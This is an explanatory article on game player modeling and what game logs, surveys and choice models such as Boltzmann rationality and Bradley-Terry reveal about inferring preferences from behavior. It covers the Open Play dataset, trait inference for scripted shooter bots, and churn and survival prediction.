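# What game player modeling shows about inferring human preferences from behavior

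## Player models, preferences and reward inference: the background

Player modeling is the study of computational models of people who play games. A player model uses data about a person, most often a record of what they did in a game, to predict something about them, such as their next move, how a level felt to them, or why they play. Game companies build these models to balance difficulty, choose content and identify customers who are about to leave. Several methods for teaching AI systems what people want use the same kind of evidence, inferring preferences from choices and comparisons. In games, researchers can often check such inferences against something else they know about the player.

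People use the term "player modeling" loosely. *An Inclusive Taxonomy of Player Modeling* (Smith, Lewis and colleagues, 2011) notes that it can refer to anything from a machine-learned predictor of actions to a designer's description of how players ought to react. *Player Modeling* (Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, 2013) narrows the term to models of what players think, do and feel, built on data from real people or on theories that researchers have tested. The narrower sense is the useful one for inferring preferences, because a designer's expectation is not evidence about a player.

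### What goes into a player model and what comes out

Telemetry is the automatic record of what players do in a game, including their sessions, moves, purchases and matches. A typical entry records an event, such as a death, with a time stamp and some context, such as where in the level it happened and what caused it. Analysts use these events to compute summary numbers like completion time or deaths per hour.

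A model built on telemetry can be used to predict a player's actions or to infer their experience or motives. Predictions about actions are the easiest to check, because the same log later records what the player did. *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces* (2026) used telemetry from 11,080 players of the cleaning game *PowerWash Simulator*. The task was to predict how a player would move around a fire station from how the same player had earlier cleaned a back garden and a bungalow.

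Experience, meaning what someone thought or felt while playing, leaves no such record. Yannakakis and colleagues pointed out that a player who hardly touches the controls may be absorbed in a puzzle or bored and doing something else, and the numbers look the same either way. So researchers have to ask the player, get an observer to label the footage, or attach sensors. They learn about motives, the reasons a person plays, mostly from questionnaires.

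In their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that each target of player modeling needs its own ground truth. They discuss two industrial models trained on streams of game events. One learned to fill in hidden events and the other to predict session counts, but neither result validates a psychological interpretation of what the model learned. This is easy to forget because a model that predicts purchases well looks very much like a model of what customers want.

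### From four types to models trained on logs

The best-known account of why people play is Richard Bartle's *Hearts, Clubs, Diamonds, Spades*, published in 1996. It grew out of a bulletin-board debate that ran from November 1989 to May 1990, in which about 30 highly experienced players of a commercial British MUD (a multi-user dungeon, the text-based ancestor of today's online worlds) discussed what people want from such a game. Bartle, the game's senior administrator, summarized several hundred postings and found four kinds of fun. Achievers pursue points and levels, explorers want to find out how the world works, socializers come for the other people, and killers enjoy imposing themselves on others, usually by attacking them. Bartle thought that many players, if not most, have one primary style and use the others to support it. For example, an achiever chats to learn where the treasure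 is.

Bartle also considered inferring players' preferences directly from transcripts of play. He judged this very difficult outside narrow domains and suggested a short anonymous questionnaire instead.

In *Motivations of Play in MMORPGs* (2005), Nick Yee, then at Stanford, turned Bartle's types and earlier survey answers into 40 questions and put them to about 3,000 players of massively multiplayer online role-playing games such as *EverQuest*. He then ran a factor analysis, a technique that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. He found ten motives in three broad groups: achievement, social and immersion. Scores on the three groups correlated with one another at less than 0.10. This is a problem for Bartle's types, because the correlations would be clearly negative if one dominant motive suppressed the rest. Bartle's explorer type also split across two groups, with interest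 in the game's mechanics falling under achievement and the love of discovering places under immersion. Yee conceded that the method can only find motives that the questions already touch on.

The preferences players report also depend on how the question is asked. In a follow-up survey, *Primary Motivations*, players had to pick the single motive most important to them. Making progress came first by a fair margin and becoming powerful was in the bottom three, although leveling up fast and becoming powerful had belonged to the same motive in the 40-question survey. Yannakakis and colleagues cite a related problem with ratings of game experience, which are less consistent than comparisons and more affected by the order in which people play.

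By the late 2000s, game logs were good enough for researchers to model players without asking them questions. For *Player Modeling using Self-Organization in Tomb Raider* (2009), Drachen, Canossa and Yannakakis used data that the publisher Eidos had collected from people playing *Tomb Raider: Underworld* at home. Of 25,240 players, they kept the 1,365 who had finished the game. They described each player by six numbers: the shares of deaths due to opponents, to the environment and to falls, the total number of deaths, the completion time, and the number of requests for help with puzzles. Total deaths ranged from 16 to 458, and completion times from under three hours to almost 29. The researchers then used a neural network that places similar players near each other on a map. This produced four clusters, which they labeled in terms of the game's design.

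The clusters describe types of play. The data included no self-reports, so a player who fell 200 times and never asked for a hint might have been proud, stubborn or unaware that hints existed. The clusters also cover only players who finished the game, about one in twenty.

Other researchers have compared surveys with logs. Yee, Ducheneaut and Nelson (2012), in *Online gaming motivations scale*, tested a new questionnaire on 2,072 players in the United States and 645 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and compared their answers with their behavior in the game. Billieux, Van der Linden and colleagues (2013), in *Why do you play World of Warcraft?*, compared the motives 690 French-speaking players reported in a survey with their achievements in the game's public database. The competition motive was associated mainly with achievements earned by fighting other players, and the discovery motive with exploration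 and quests. Role-play, customization and escapism were not associated with any category of achievement. Someone can log in every night to forget about work without that motive showing in their achievements, though richer telemetry might reveal it.

Yee derived his motives from players' answers, whereas self-determination theory starts from three needs that it treats as vital for a full life. It is a general theory of motivation associated with the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. Autonomy is the need to feel in control of one's life and willing in one's actions; competence is the need to act effectively; relatedness is the need to feel connected to others and valued by them. Needs can also be actively frustrated, for example by coercion, repeated failure or exclusion, which is more than a lack of satisfaction. Games researchers like the theory because it offers a link from play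 to well-being. *The Basic Needs in Games Scale (BANGS)* (Ballou, Denisova and colleagues, 2023) presents a questionnaire with three statements on the satisfaction of each need and three on its frustration. The scores are still self-reports, since players mark on a seven-point scale how far they agree, for instance, that they could play the game in the way they wanted.

### Saying, choosing and doing well

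Suppose a player has logged 1,000 hours in a game and calls it a waste of time. What does this person want?

A player may spend 1,000 hours on a game and still rate it poorly when asked. A stated preference is what people say they want, value or enjoy, and by that measure the game ranks low. A revealed preference is what an observer infers people want from what they choose over the available options, and by that measure the game ranks near the top. Welfare is how well things go for the person, which can't be determined from either the rating or the hours. The player may have spent happy evenings with friends and felt some embarrassment about the total afterwards, or may have kept playing out of habit when they would rather have done almost anything else. The revealed preference also depends on the choice set, the options open at the moment of choice. If the alternative was a dull evening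 alone, the hours show only that the player preferred the game to that.

Companies mostly track behavior. They measure retention and its opposite, churn, which is when a player leaves the game. Analysts usually define churn as no activity for a fixed number of days. Luo and colleagues accept retention as an observable outcome but say it doesn't directly measure enjoyment. Long hours don't show harm either. Billieux and colleagues studied *World of Warcraft* players who averaged 25 hours a week and found that heavy involvement did not necessarily go with damage to daily life. This evidence is limited because the players volunteered, many through gaming forums, and reported the damage themselves.

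### Reward functions and noisy choice

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, has a more formal vocabulary for preferences. A reward function describes numerically what an agent is trying to obtain. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of an action, written Q(a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on. If a chess win earns 1 and nothing else earns any reward, the Q of a move is the agent's chance of winning after it.

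Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for behavior that is already optimal. They began by characterizing all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. There are always several, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal. Researchers call this issue identifiability, meaning whether the data could in principle single out one reward function.

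Real people also blunder, and an observer who assumes perfect play can explain a blunder only as a wish to lose. The usual remedy is to assume Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over every available action b, including a. The parameter β controls how random the player's choices are. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. If the only two actions are worth 2 and 1, the player chooses the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

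*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. One argument for it, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), considers a person who settles for good enough, so that their average reward falls short of the best by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes nothing further about the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the formula is useful but argues that inferring people's preferences and values accurately takes richer models of limited rationality.

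The formula has a built-in commitment that is easy to miss. Divide the probability of one action by that of another and the sum cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β(Q(a) − Q(b)))

No third option appears in the formula, so the odds between a and b cannot depend on what else is on offer. Suppose a player likes racing and dueling equally and picks each half the time. If a second dueling arena is added that differs only in its wallpaper, the formula predicts that the player will choose racing a third of the time, though the player's taste hasn't changed. Pitis finds this property compelling for independent actions but wrong for similar ones. Games with a known goal can test whether people's errors follow the formula at all.

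Much of the data for training AI systems consists of comparisons: a person sees two answers, or two clips of behavior, and picks the better one. Preference learning fits a model of what people prefer to such comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which each item i has a score u(i):

P(i over j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options. If the choice set holds only i and j, the sum has two terms, and writing u for βQ gives Bradley-Terry exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the two names in just this way. Dividing top and bottom by exp(βQ(i)) gives the form in which the model most often appears:

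P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(i) − Q(j))))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their Q-values, multiplied by β. Adding 10 to every Q leaves this probability unchanged, as does doubling every Q while halving β. Comparisons alone are therefore not enough to distinguish a person with strong preferences and a noisy choice process from one with mild preferences and a less noisy process.

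The formula also doesn't specify what people compare. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) observed that nearly all work on clips of behavior assumes people add up the reward inside each clip. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The sum favors the speeding car because it has lost nothing so far. The same logistic formula predicted real human choices better when they scored clips by regret, which measures how far decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A mismatch between the assumed model of choice and how people actually choose is called misspecification.

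### One scale for different results

Simple arithmetic relates the correlations that psychologists usually report to the pairwise accuracy that machine-learning researchers often report. Pairwise accuracy is how often a model correctly predicts which of two people or items ranks higher, and guessing at random would score 50%.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. If there are no ties and the model gets a share p of the pairs right, it gets 1 − p wrong, so tau = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

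Converting tau to the ordinary correlation r requires assuming that prediction and outcome are jointly normal. For two people drawn at random, the difference between their predicted scores and the difference between their actual scores are then also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The two differences have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is the pairwise accuracy. Since tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, r = sin(π·tau/2).

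| Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

So 80% accuracy is a strong result, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81, while a correlation of 0.07 means about 52% accuracy, barely better than chance. *Motivations for Play in Online Games* (Yee, 2006) compared each motive with players' self-reported weekly hours of play. The largest correlation was 0.22, for the achievement group of motives among men. Someone who knew nothing about two men except their achievement scores would correctly pick the one who plays more about 57% of the time.

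The conversion to r is rough for skewed quantities like spending, where a few players account for most of the total. Accuracy also rises when researchers drop the close pairs, even though the model hasn't changed. It also depends on whether the test compares different people (between-person) or compares someone with their own average (within-person). A model may rank heavy players above light ones very well but be useless for predicting which evenings any of them will enjoy.

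### Why games make a good test

An economist watching a shopper does not know what the shopper wants or which purchases were mistakes. Games remove some of that uncertainty. Their rules are explicit, so a researcher can often list the legal moves and work out what each would have led to. A single game's log can also record every move that people make while playing at home in their own time.

Sometimes the goal is known as well. In chess it is to win, and a strong program can estimate the value of every move, so researchers can measure errors without guessing the player's preferences. *BehaviorFormer* (2026), a model that looks for recurring patterns in play, addresses open-ended games such as *Minecraft*, where players follow no clear goal and there is no ground truth for what counts as a pattern. Even in chess, the player's goal may differ from the goal of the game. A parent might leave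 a queen hanging so that a child can win, which is a terrible move in chess terms but serves the parent's purpose.

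## What a game log records and what it leaves out

The rules of a game determine what a player can do at each moment, but a researcher can work out which options a player had only if the log records enough of the game's state. Often it records much less. Analysts group the logged events into sessions, summarize each player's sessions, and convert the summary into the numbers a model learns from. Each step loses information, which can make a player seem to have a preference they don't have. For example, a player who never collects coins may dislike them or may never have come across one.

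### The Open Play dataset

*Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes a public dataset that links people's play on several platforms to surveys about their mood, motives and sleep. The researchers screened 34,922 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to find adults aged 18 to 40 who did at least half their playing on the platforms covered and would share their accounts. Of the people screened, 2,544 qualified, and 1,978 of those completed at least one survey. The surveys ran for 12 weeks, and were daily for the first 30 days in the US. The Xbox and Nintendo logs go back about three and a half years. The logs from Steam, the main online store for PC games, cover three to twelve months because the researchers collected them with their own web app during the study.

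More people shared logs than qualified for the surveys. Ballou's later analysis of the same data, *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play*, covers 1.5 million hours of play from 3,768 adults.

| Platform | What the log holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | Game, start time and length of each session | Games from other publishers |
| Xbox (US only) | Genre, start time and length of each session | Titles, which Microsoft replaced with random codes |
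| Steam | Minutes per game in each hour | Exact start and end times, and play the user keeps private |
| iPhone and Android | Minutes of gaming per day, taken from screenshots | Individual games, and more than half of the days |

*Open Play* (Przybylski, Ballou and Foldes, 2026), the dataset's entry at the UK Data Service, describes a more ambitious plan, with 7,000 players representative of the UK and logs from Sony as well as Nintendo and Microsoft. The finished dataset has no PlayStation data.

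### From events to features

Game logs can miss whole platforms. The Open Play data leave out PlayStation, which Ballou and colleagues put at about 19% of the gaming market, and PC games outside Steam, which they put at another 11%. The data also lack some Switch games, which account for 37% or 42% of playtime on that console, depending on which of the paper's two figures one uses. *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) reports that engaged players in the two countries use 2.8 platforms on average, yet 73% of the people who qualified for Open Play linked only one. Someone who plays long PlayStation games every evening and uses a Switch on the train will appear in these data as a light player who prefers short Nintendo sessions.

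Even when a log covers the platform someone plays on, it's hard to tell when they are playing. *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) used logs from two companies. For the shooter *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, a session began when the player entered the game's central hub. When it ended was less clear, because the player might start another round, return to the hub or walk away with the game running. Some sessions had the same start time but different end times, so the researchers merged them and kept the latest end time.

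Open Play joined adjacent sessions of the same game and dropped those under a minute, along with time spent in streaming apps and stores. This merged or removed 57% of the Nintendo rows and 87% of the Xbox rows, most of them shorter than five minutes. It then deleted sessions longer than eight hours as probably idle, sessions dated in the future, and stretches with three or more games running at once. These rules removed another 12.4% of Nintendo sessions and 2.2% of Xbox sessions. Because the eight-hour rule considers only length, it still counts a game left paused for seven hours as play and deletes a session with nine hours of real play.

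Steam counts each open game separately, so in 21% of the player-hours the total came to more than 60 minutes. The researchers scaled those hours down to 60 minutes and kept the proportions between games. If someone leaves a management game running for a full hour and plays a shooter for 30 minutes of it, the corrected record shows 40 minutes for the management game and 20 for the shooter, even if the management game sat in the background the whole time. The median correction was only about two minutes, but the corrected record still gives too much time to games left open in the background.

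Shared accounts are harder still, because these logs don't record when the player changes. If a father and daughter use one account for strategy games and *Animal Crossing*, their combined play looks like that of one person with broad tastes. Ballou and colleagues say that idling and sharing probably inflate some of their playtime figures, but can't say by how much.

Studies of game logs can also leave out people who stopped playing. Open Play required some logged play in the previous two weeks, which excluded anyone who had given up gaming. Nintendo invited 342,825 *Animal Crossing* players to the survey by Johannes and colleagues, and 6,011 responded. Only 2,756 of those had logged play in the two weeks the survey asked about. Within a single game, someone who quits on the second level never faces the choices on the tenth, and the *Tomb Raider* study excluded such players. The log also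 doesn't record why someone stopped playing. The player may have become bored, started a new job or moved to another game.

The last step compresses what remains into features, the numbers a model takes as input. For each person, Ballou computed features such as weekly hours of play, number of sessions, spread across genres, and the share of play in their three busiest hours of the day. He calls the data "wide but shallow" because they cover an average of 19.6 games per player but don't record what happened inside each game.

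These features are easy to misread as tastes. Women in the sample averaged 5.2 hours a week and men 8.1. The gap might reflect how much they like games, but it might equally reflect caring duties, work schedules or which devices they own. The analysis also leaves out phones, and at least among teenagers, girls do a larger share of their playing on phones and tablets than boys do. Ballou concludes that the data can't separate differences in access from differences in preference.

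### Hours logged and hours remembered

Players' own estimates of their playtime don't fill these gaps very well. In the Open Play data, reported and logged playtime correlated at only 0.28. Ballou and colleagues had planned this comparison as a basic check on the data, and the check passed because the correlation was positive. By the conversion given earlier, if one player reported more hours than another, that player would also have more logged hours about 59% of the time.

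Johannes and colleagues found a somewhat closer match between logged and reported playtime when they asked about one game over two weeks. Each extra logged hour went with about 30 more reported minutes in *Animal Crossing* and about 20 in *Plants vs. Zombies*. Logged time explained 16% and 15% of the variation in the reports, equivalent to correlations of about 0.4. On average, *Animal Crossing* players overestimated their two-week total by only half an hour, because large overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. The standard deviation of the error was almost 16 hours.

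Bad memory does not explain all of the mismatch between logged and reported hours. Open Play's questions covered all play on the platforms participants had linked, but its Nintendo logs covered only Nintendo's own games. Someone who accurately reported ten hours on another publisher's Switch game would seem to have overreported by ten hours. Noise in the logs also flattens the slope between logged and reported hours, even if players remember perfectly.

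The errors may also differ between groups. Ballou cites an early analysis of *EverQuest II* in which women played about 15% more hours a week than men and were more likely to under-report their time. A survey of the same players would have shrunk that difference or even reversed it. A log is therefore usually better than a survey for measuring time in a single game, but it may leave out more of a person's total gaming than the person would forget.

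### The same count, different chances

Even a perfect record of a player's actions leaves out part of the evidence, because what an action shows about the player's preferences depends on the options available. Suppose Ana and Ben each pick up six coins in a level, but Ana comes within reach of only eight coins while Ben comes within reach of 30.

| | Coins taken | Chances | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
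| Ana | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Ben | 6 | 30 | 20% |

A model given only the first column rates Ana and Ben as equally keen on coins. The Boltzmann formula gives different results when applied to each chance to take or leave a coin. The value of taking a coin relative to leaving it, multiplied by β, is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share taken. For Ana this is ln(6/2), or about 1.1, so she likes coins enough to go and get them. For Ben it is ln(6/24), or about −1.4, so on the whole he would rather leave them.

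If the learner wrongly assumes that Ana also had 30 chances, her score becomes −1.4 too, and the learner infers that she dislikes coins even though she took three out of every four. The learner can't estimate the preference of a third player who never came across a coin. A raw count would record a zero for that player, which a careless analyst would read as indifference.

Deciding what counts as a chance to collect a coin also takes judgment. A coin behind a wall of bullets is riskier to collect than one in the open, and a player might not notice either one. A useful record therefore needs to include the situation as well as the options.

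The Open Play researchers could learn about the options missing from the logs only by asking players. US participants answered a daily question about what they would most likely have done if they hadn't played. Of 14,041 answers, about 4,200 named other digital media and about 2,000 named sleep, eating or exercise. An hour of play that replaced scrolling on a phone is weaker evidence that someone loves games than an hour that replaced sleep. Ballou and colleagues concede that asking about a hypothetical alternative has obvious flaws.

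### Testing the inference on players with known traits

Researchers can't look up how much a real player likes collecting things. They could compare a model's estimate with the player's questionnaire answers, but they often studied behavior to avoid relying on questionnaires. In *Beyond Asking*, Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial players and setting their traits themselves.

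The players are scripted bots in a scrolling shooter, a game in which a ship flies up the screen through enemy fire. Each bot has four traits, set between 0 and 1:

- Dodging controls how well the bot avoids bullets, mainly through its reaction interval, which runs from 420 milliseconds at 0 down to 80 at 1.
- Collecting controls how often the bot goes after rewards. Every two seconds it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it is willing to chase rewards if the number is below its collecting score.
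- Aggression works in the same way for chasing enemies, and also controls how close the bot gets to them.
- Ability use is the chance that the bot fires a missile or turns on a short burst of invulnerability when there is a good opportunity to do so.

Setting a trait's value in code doesn't guarantee that it affects behavior, so the researchers ran each of the four traits at six levels, five times per level. They accepted a trait only if a separate measure of behavior changed steadily with it and the other traits' measures did not, and all four traits passed.

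Each session became a plain-text record. At selected moments, the record lists the ship's health, the distance to the nearest bullet, the number of enemies and the bot's choice, including rewards it passed up. It also gives regular totals, such as five rewards dropped and two picked up. It doesn't include what would have happened if the bot had chosen differently.

Several methods estimated the bots' traits from 90 test sessions. Two were the large language models GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.5, which received instructions and a fixed set of examples with known traits. Another method used a single hand-picked statistic for each trait, and the rest learned from 210 sessions labeled with the true traits. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means that a method ranked the bots exactly right and 0 means that its ranking was unrelated to the true one.

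| Method | Dodging | Collecting | Aggression | Ability use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on 17 behavioral features | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| One statistic per trait | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Most similar known session | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
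| Eight player types, blended | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Eight player types, one per bot | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Regression on text embeddings | 0.65 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Regression on features did best, but it needs hundreds of players whose true traits are known, and no human players meet that condition. Sorting the bots into eight types lost a good deal of information, which is a reason to be cautious about player typologies. The embedding method, which summarizes the text of the whole record as one list of numbers, did not capture the collecting trait at all, probably because that trait depends on matching particular offers to particular responses, and the summary averages those details away.

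Almost every method had its worst or near-worst result on collecting because of how the standard levels supply rewards. Rewards drop from destroyed enemies, so a bot that rarely fights rarely has anything to collect, and a keen collector behaves almost identically to an indifferent one. When Lu and colleagues built a level that supplied rewards directly, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for collecting rose from 0.43 to 0.92, and every method they tried there reached at least 0.84. That test had only 30 sessions, but the improvement is too large and too consistent across methods to attribute to better interpretation of the logs.

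The researchers also tested how much the written record of options mattered. They removed the information about what each bot could have done and compared 300 pairs of runs. Because the setup differed from the main test, only the changes are comparable:

| | Dodging | Collecting | Aggression | Ability use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options recorded | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Options removed | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

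Lu and colleagues conclude that removing the options from the record lowers scores for exactly the traits that depend on opportunity. The results clearly support this for ability use. For collecting, the loss of 0.04 is slightly smaller than the 0.05 that aggression gained, so it could easily be noise. Changing the level made a much larger difference to the collecting score than changing the record did, and recording the options a player declined is of little use if the level contained hardly any.

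Wrong inferences did harm when they were used to design levels. Five bots, from novice to expert, played levels whose difficulty was adjusted to a trait profile. Four survived when the profile was their true one, and four when it was GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate. None survived when the profile belonged to a different bot. Each combination was run only once, but the contrast is hard to dismiss.

There is much less evidence from people. Twelve participants played a standard level and filled in a questionnaire, then played one level based on their answers and another based on their behavior, without knowing which was which. All twelve got a higher ability score on the behavior-based level than on the standard one, while scores on the questionnaire-based level rose for some and fell for others. A language model assigned those scores from the logs, so they don't show that anyone enjoyed the level more.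 Lu and colleagues call a sample of twelve "directional rather than conclusive."

### When the learner assumes the wrong options

Methods that infer a reward function from behavior usually assume that the learner knows which actions the person could choose from. The Boltzmann formula depends on this assumption because it sums over every available action. If the learner has the wrong list of actions, it fits the wrong formula, even if the person chooses exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts.

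*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections. Such a robot treats what a person did as roughly the best choice from some set, such as all the routes the person could have demonstrated, but the designer may have specified that set wrongly. The paper classifies these mistakes and finds that different kinds affect the inferred reward and the robot's performance differently. Surprisingly, some kinds neither help nor hurt on average.

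Suppose a player can take a coin, a gem or a shield, and a learner uses the Boltzmann formula to infer the player's preferences without knowing about the shield. If the learner ignores the times the player took the shield, it still estimates the odds between coin and gem correctly, unless the shield is a close substitute for one of them.

Now suppose the learner's list of options also includes a key that was never on offer. The formula gives any option of ordinary value a reasonable chance of being picked, so if the player takes no key in 100 choices, the best explanation is that the player finds keys extremely unattractive. More data strengthens this false conclusion rather than correcting it, because the error is in the list of options. An analyst would make the same mistake about bots that rarely fight by assuming they had as many rewards to collect as everyone else.

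When people compare two AI answers, it is easier to know what options they had, because whoever collects the comparisons decides which two answers to show and can keep both on file. Logs of ordinary use are more like game logs, in that they may not show which options a person knew about. If someone never asks an AI assistant to translate anything, they may have no use for translation, or they may not know that the assistant can do it.

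## Predicting what players will do from what they have done

Game companies mostly use their logs to forecast who will leave, how long people will play and how much they will spend. These forecasts don't require a theory of what players want. An analyst takes a stretch of past play, called the observation window, turns it into features, and trains a model to predict a label, an outcome the log records later.

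### Deciding who has left

Most games have no natural label for churn, because players who quit rarely announce it. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2018) report in *Game Data Mining Competition on Churn Prediction and Survival Analysis* that only 1% of players of the South Korean company NCSOFT who had been inactive for over a year had deleted their accounts. Analysts therefore identify churn by counting days without play.

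The choice of threshold can matter more than anything the players do. Of these four players, only the last has really quit:

| Player's habit | Longest break | Gone after 10 days? | Gone after 14 days? | Gone after 35 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays every weekend | 5 days | No | No | No |
| Plays every second weekend | 12 days | Yes | No | No |
| Plays daily, then travels for three weeks | 21 days | Yes | Yes | No |
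| Plays daily, then quits | No return | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The churn rate is 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on the threshold. A model trained on the ten-day label would partly learn to recognize people who play every second weekend.

The studies that Lee and colleagues list count a player as gone after an absence of between ten days and five weeks. With a longer threshold, fewer players are wrongly counted as gone, but by the time a player reaches it, it may be too late to win them back. Periáñez, Saas and colleagues (2017), in *Churn Prediction in Mobile Social Games*, used ten days for the biggest spenders in the mobile role-playing game *Age of Ishtaria*. They found that purchases made after returning from a ten-day break came to only 1.4% of this group's revenue. That justifies the threshold for a business concerned with income, but someone who returns and plays without paying may still like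 the game.

The features mostly measure recent activity. Periáñez and colleagues used time spent per day, the share of days with any play, purchases, number of actions and level, so that the model could carry over to other games. Hadiji, Sifa and colleagues (2014) used similar features for five free-to-play games, including session length and the time between sessions. The Berlin game company Wooga found that the best predictors were the number of logins on each of the last 14 days and a few facts such as how long ago the player had started, according to its team's account on GameAnalytics. Someone who logs in less and less often will probably stop soon, whatever the reason.

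### Players who have not left yet

Many players in any dataset are still playing when the data end. If someone joined 30 days ago and is still active, their lifetime as a player is at least 30 days, but its full length is unknown. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers have long used to study how long patients live, makes use of this partial information.

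The basic tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

S(t_j) = S(t_(j−1)) × (1 − d_j/n_j)

Here S(t_j) is the estimated share of players who last beyond time t_j, n_j is the number still under observation just before t_j, and d_j is the number who leave at t_j. The estimate starts at 1.

Suppose the data cover ten players. Two leave on their fifth day, so S falls to 0.8. Three others joined so recently that their records end on day 7. On day 10, one of the remaining five leaves, and S falls to 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Dropping the three censored players would give 4/7, or 57%, and assuming they all lasted past day 10 would give 70%. The method relies on censored players leaving at the same rate as everyone else. That could fail if, for instance, the newest players came from an advertising campaign that attracted less committed players.

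Periáñez and colleagues plotted these curves for 1.5 million players. About 80% of those who never paid had quit after one day, while 20% of the top spenders ("whales") had quit after 100 days. Part of this difference arises because people usually have to stay for a while to become top spenders.

The researchers then built a survival ensemble for 2,500 whales. It combines 1,000 decision trees, each of which groups players by features such as level and days since their last purchase, and produces a survival curve for each player. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability that someone was still playing and the outcome, counted as 1 if they were and 0 if they weren't. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The ensemble scored 0.158, compared with 0.169 for Cox regression, an older method, and 0.199 for a single curve used for everyone.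 Using information about individual players therefore reduced the error by about a fifth.

The same type of model reached an AUC of 0.96 on the simpler question of whether a player would leave at all. AUC is a form of pairwise accuracy, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen leaver than to a randomly chosen stayer. A very simple classifier reached 0.90 on the same task, which suggests that most of the signal was easy to find. Periáñez and colleagues recommend the yes-or-no version only for very short-term prediction.

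### Playtime and spending

Playtime follows surprisingly regular patterns across large populations. Sifa, Bauckhage and Drachen (2014), in *The Playtime Principle*, analyzed more than 5 billion hours of play by over 6 million people on Steam. Across more than 3,000 games, they could describe playtime with one family of curves, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

S(t) is the share of players whose total playtime exceeds t hours. The parameter λ stretches the curve. The rate of quitting falls as playtime accumulates if the parameter k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. People played the vast majority of games for less than ten hours, and very few spent more than 30 to 35 hours on any one game.

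Sifa and colleagues read too much into a curve for a whole population when they take the shared shape as a sign of fundamental properties of engagement. Suppose half of a game's players have a 50% chance of quitting in each hour, and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first hour 30% of all players quit, but only 24% of those remaining quit in the second hour, and 13% in the fifth. The rate falls because the less committed players tend to leave sooner, not because anyone becomes more attached the longer they play.

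Spending is harder to predict because so few people spend anything. One team in the competition that Lee and colleagues ran noted that often only about 3% of players in free-to-play games pay. A model that predicted no purchases from anyone would be right about 97% of the time but useless. Analysts can predict first whether someone will pay and then how much, but the second step depends on a tiny group. Periáñez and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.15% of players account for half of in-app purchases. The competition team also warned that routine data cleaning can delete these players because their spending looks like fraud or an error.

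### When the business model changes

For the 2017 competition, NCSOFT released about 100 GB of logs from 10,000 players of its martial-arts role-playing game *Blade & Soul*. Thirteen teams trained models on 4,000 players and predicted churn in two test groups of 3,000 each. A player counted as churned if they didn't play during a five-week window that began three weeks after the data ended. The three-week gap would give a company time to act on the predictions, and playing during it didn't affect the label.

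The winning team, Yokozuna Data, had an F1 score of 0.62. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged players who left, and recall, the share of leavers the model flagged. Since 30% of the players left, flagging everyone would give a precision of 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46. Five of the 13 teams scored lower. In the first test group, the winners flagged 69% of the leavers, but 45% of the players they flagged stayed.

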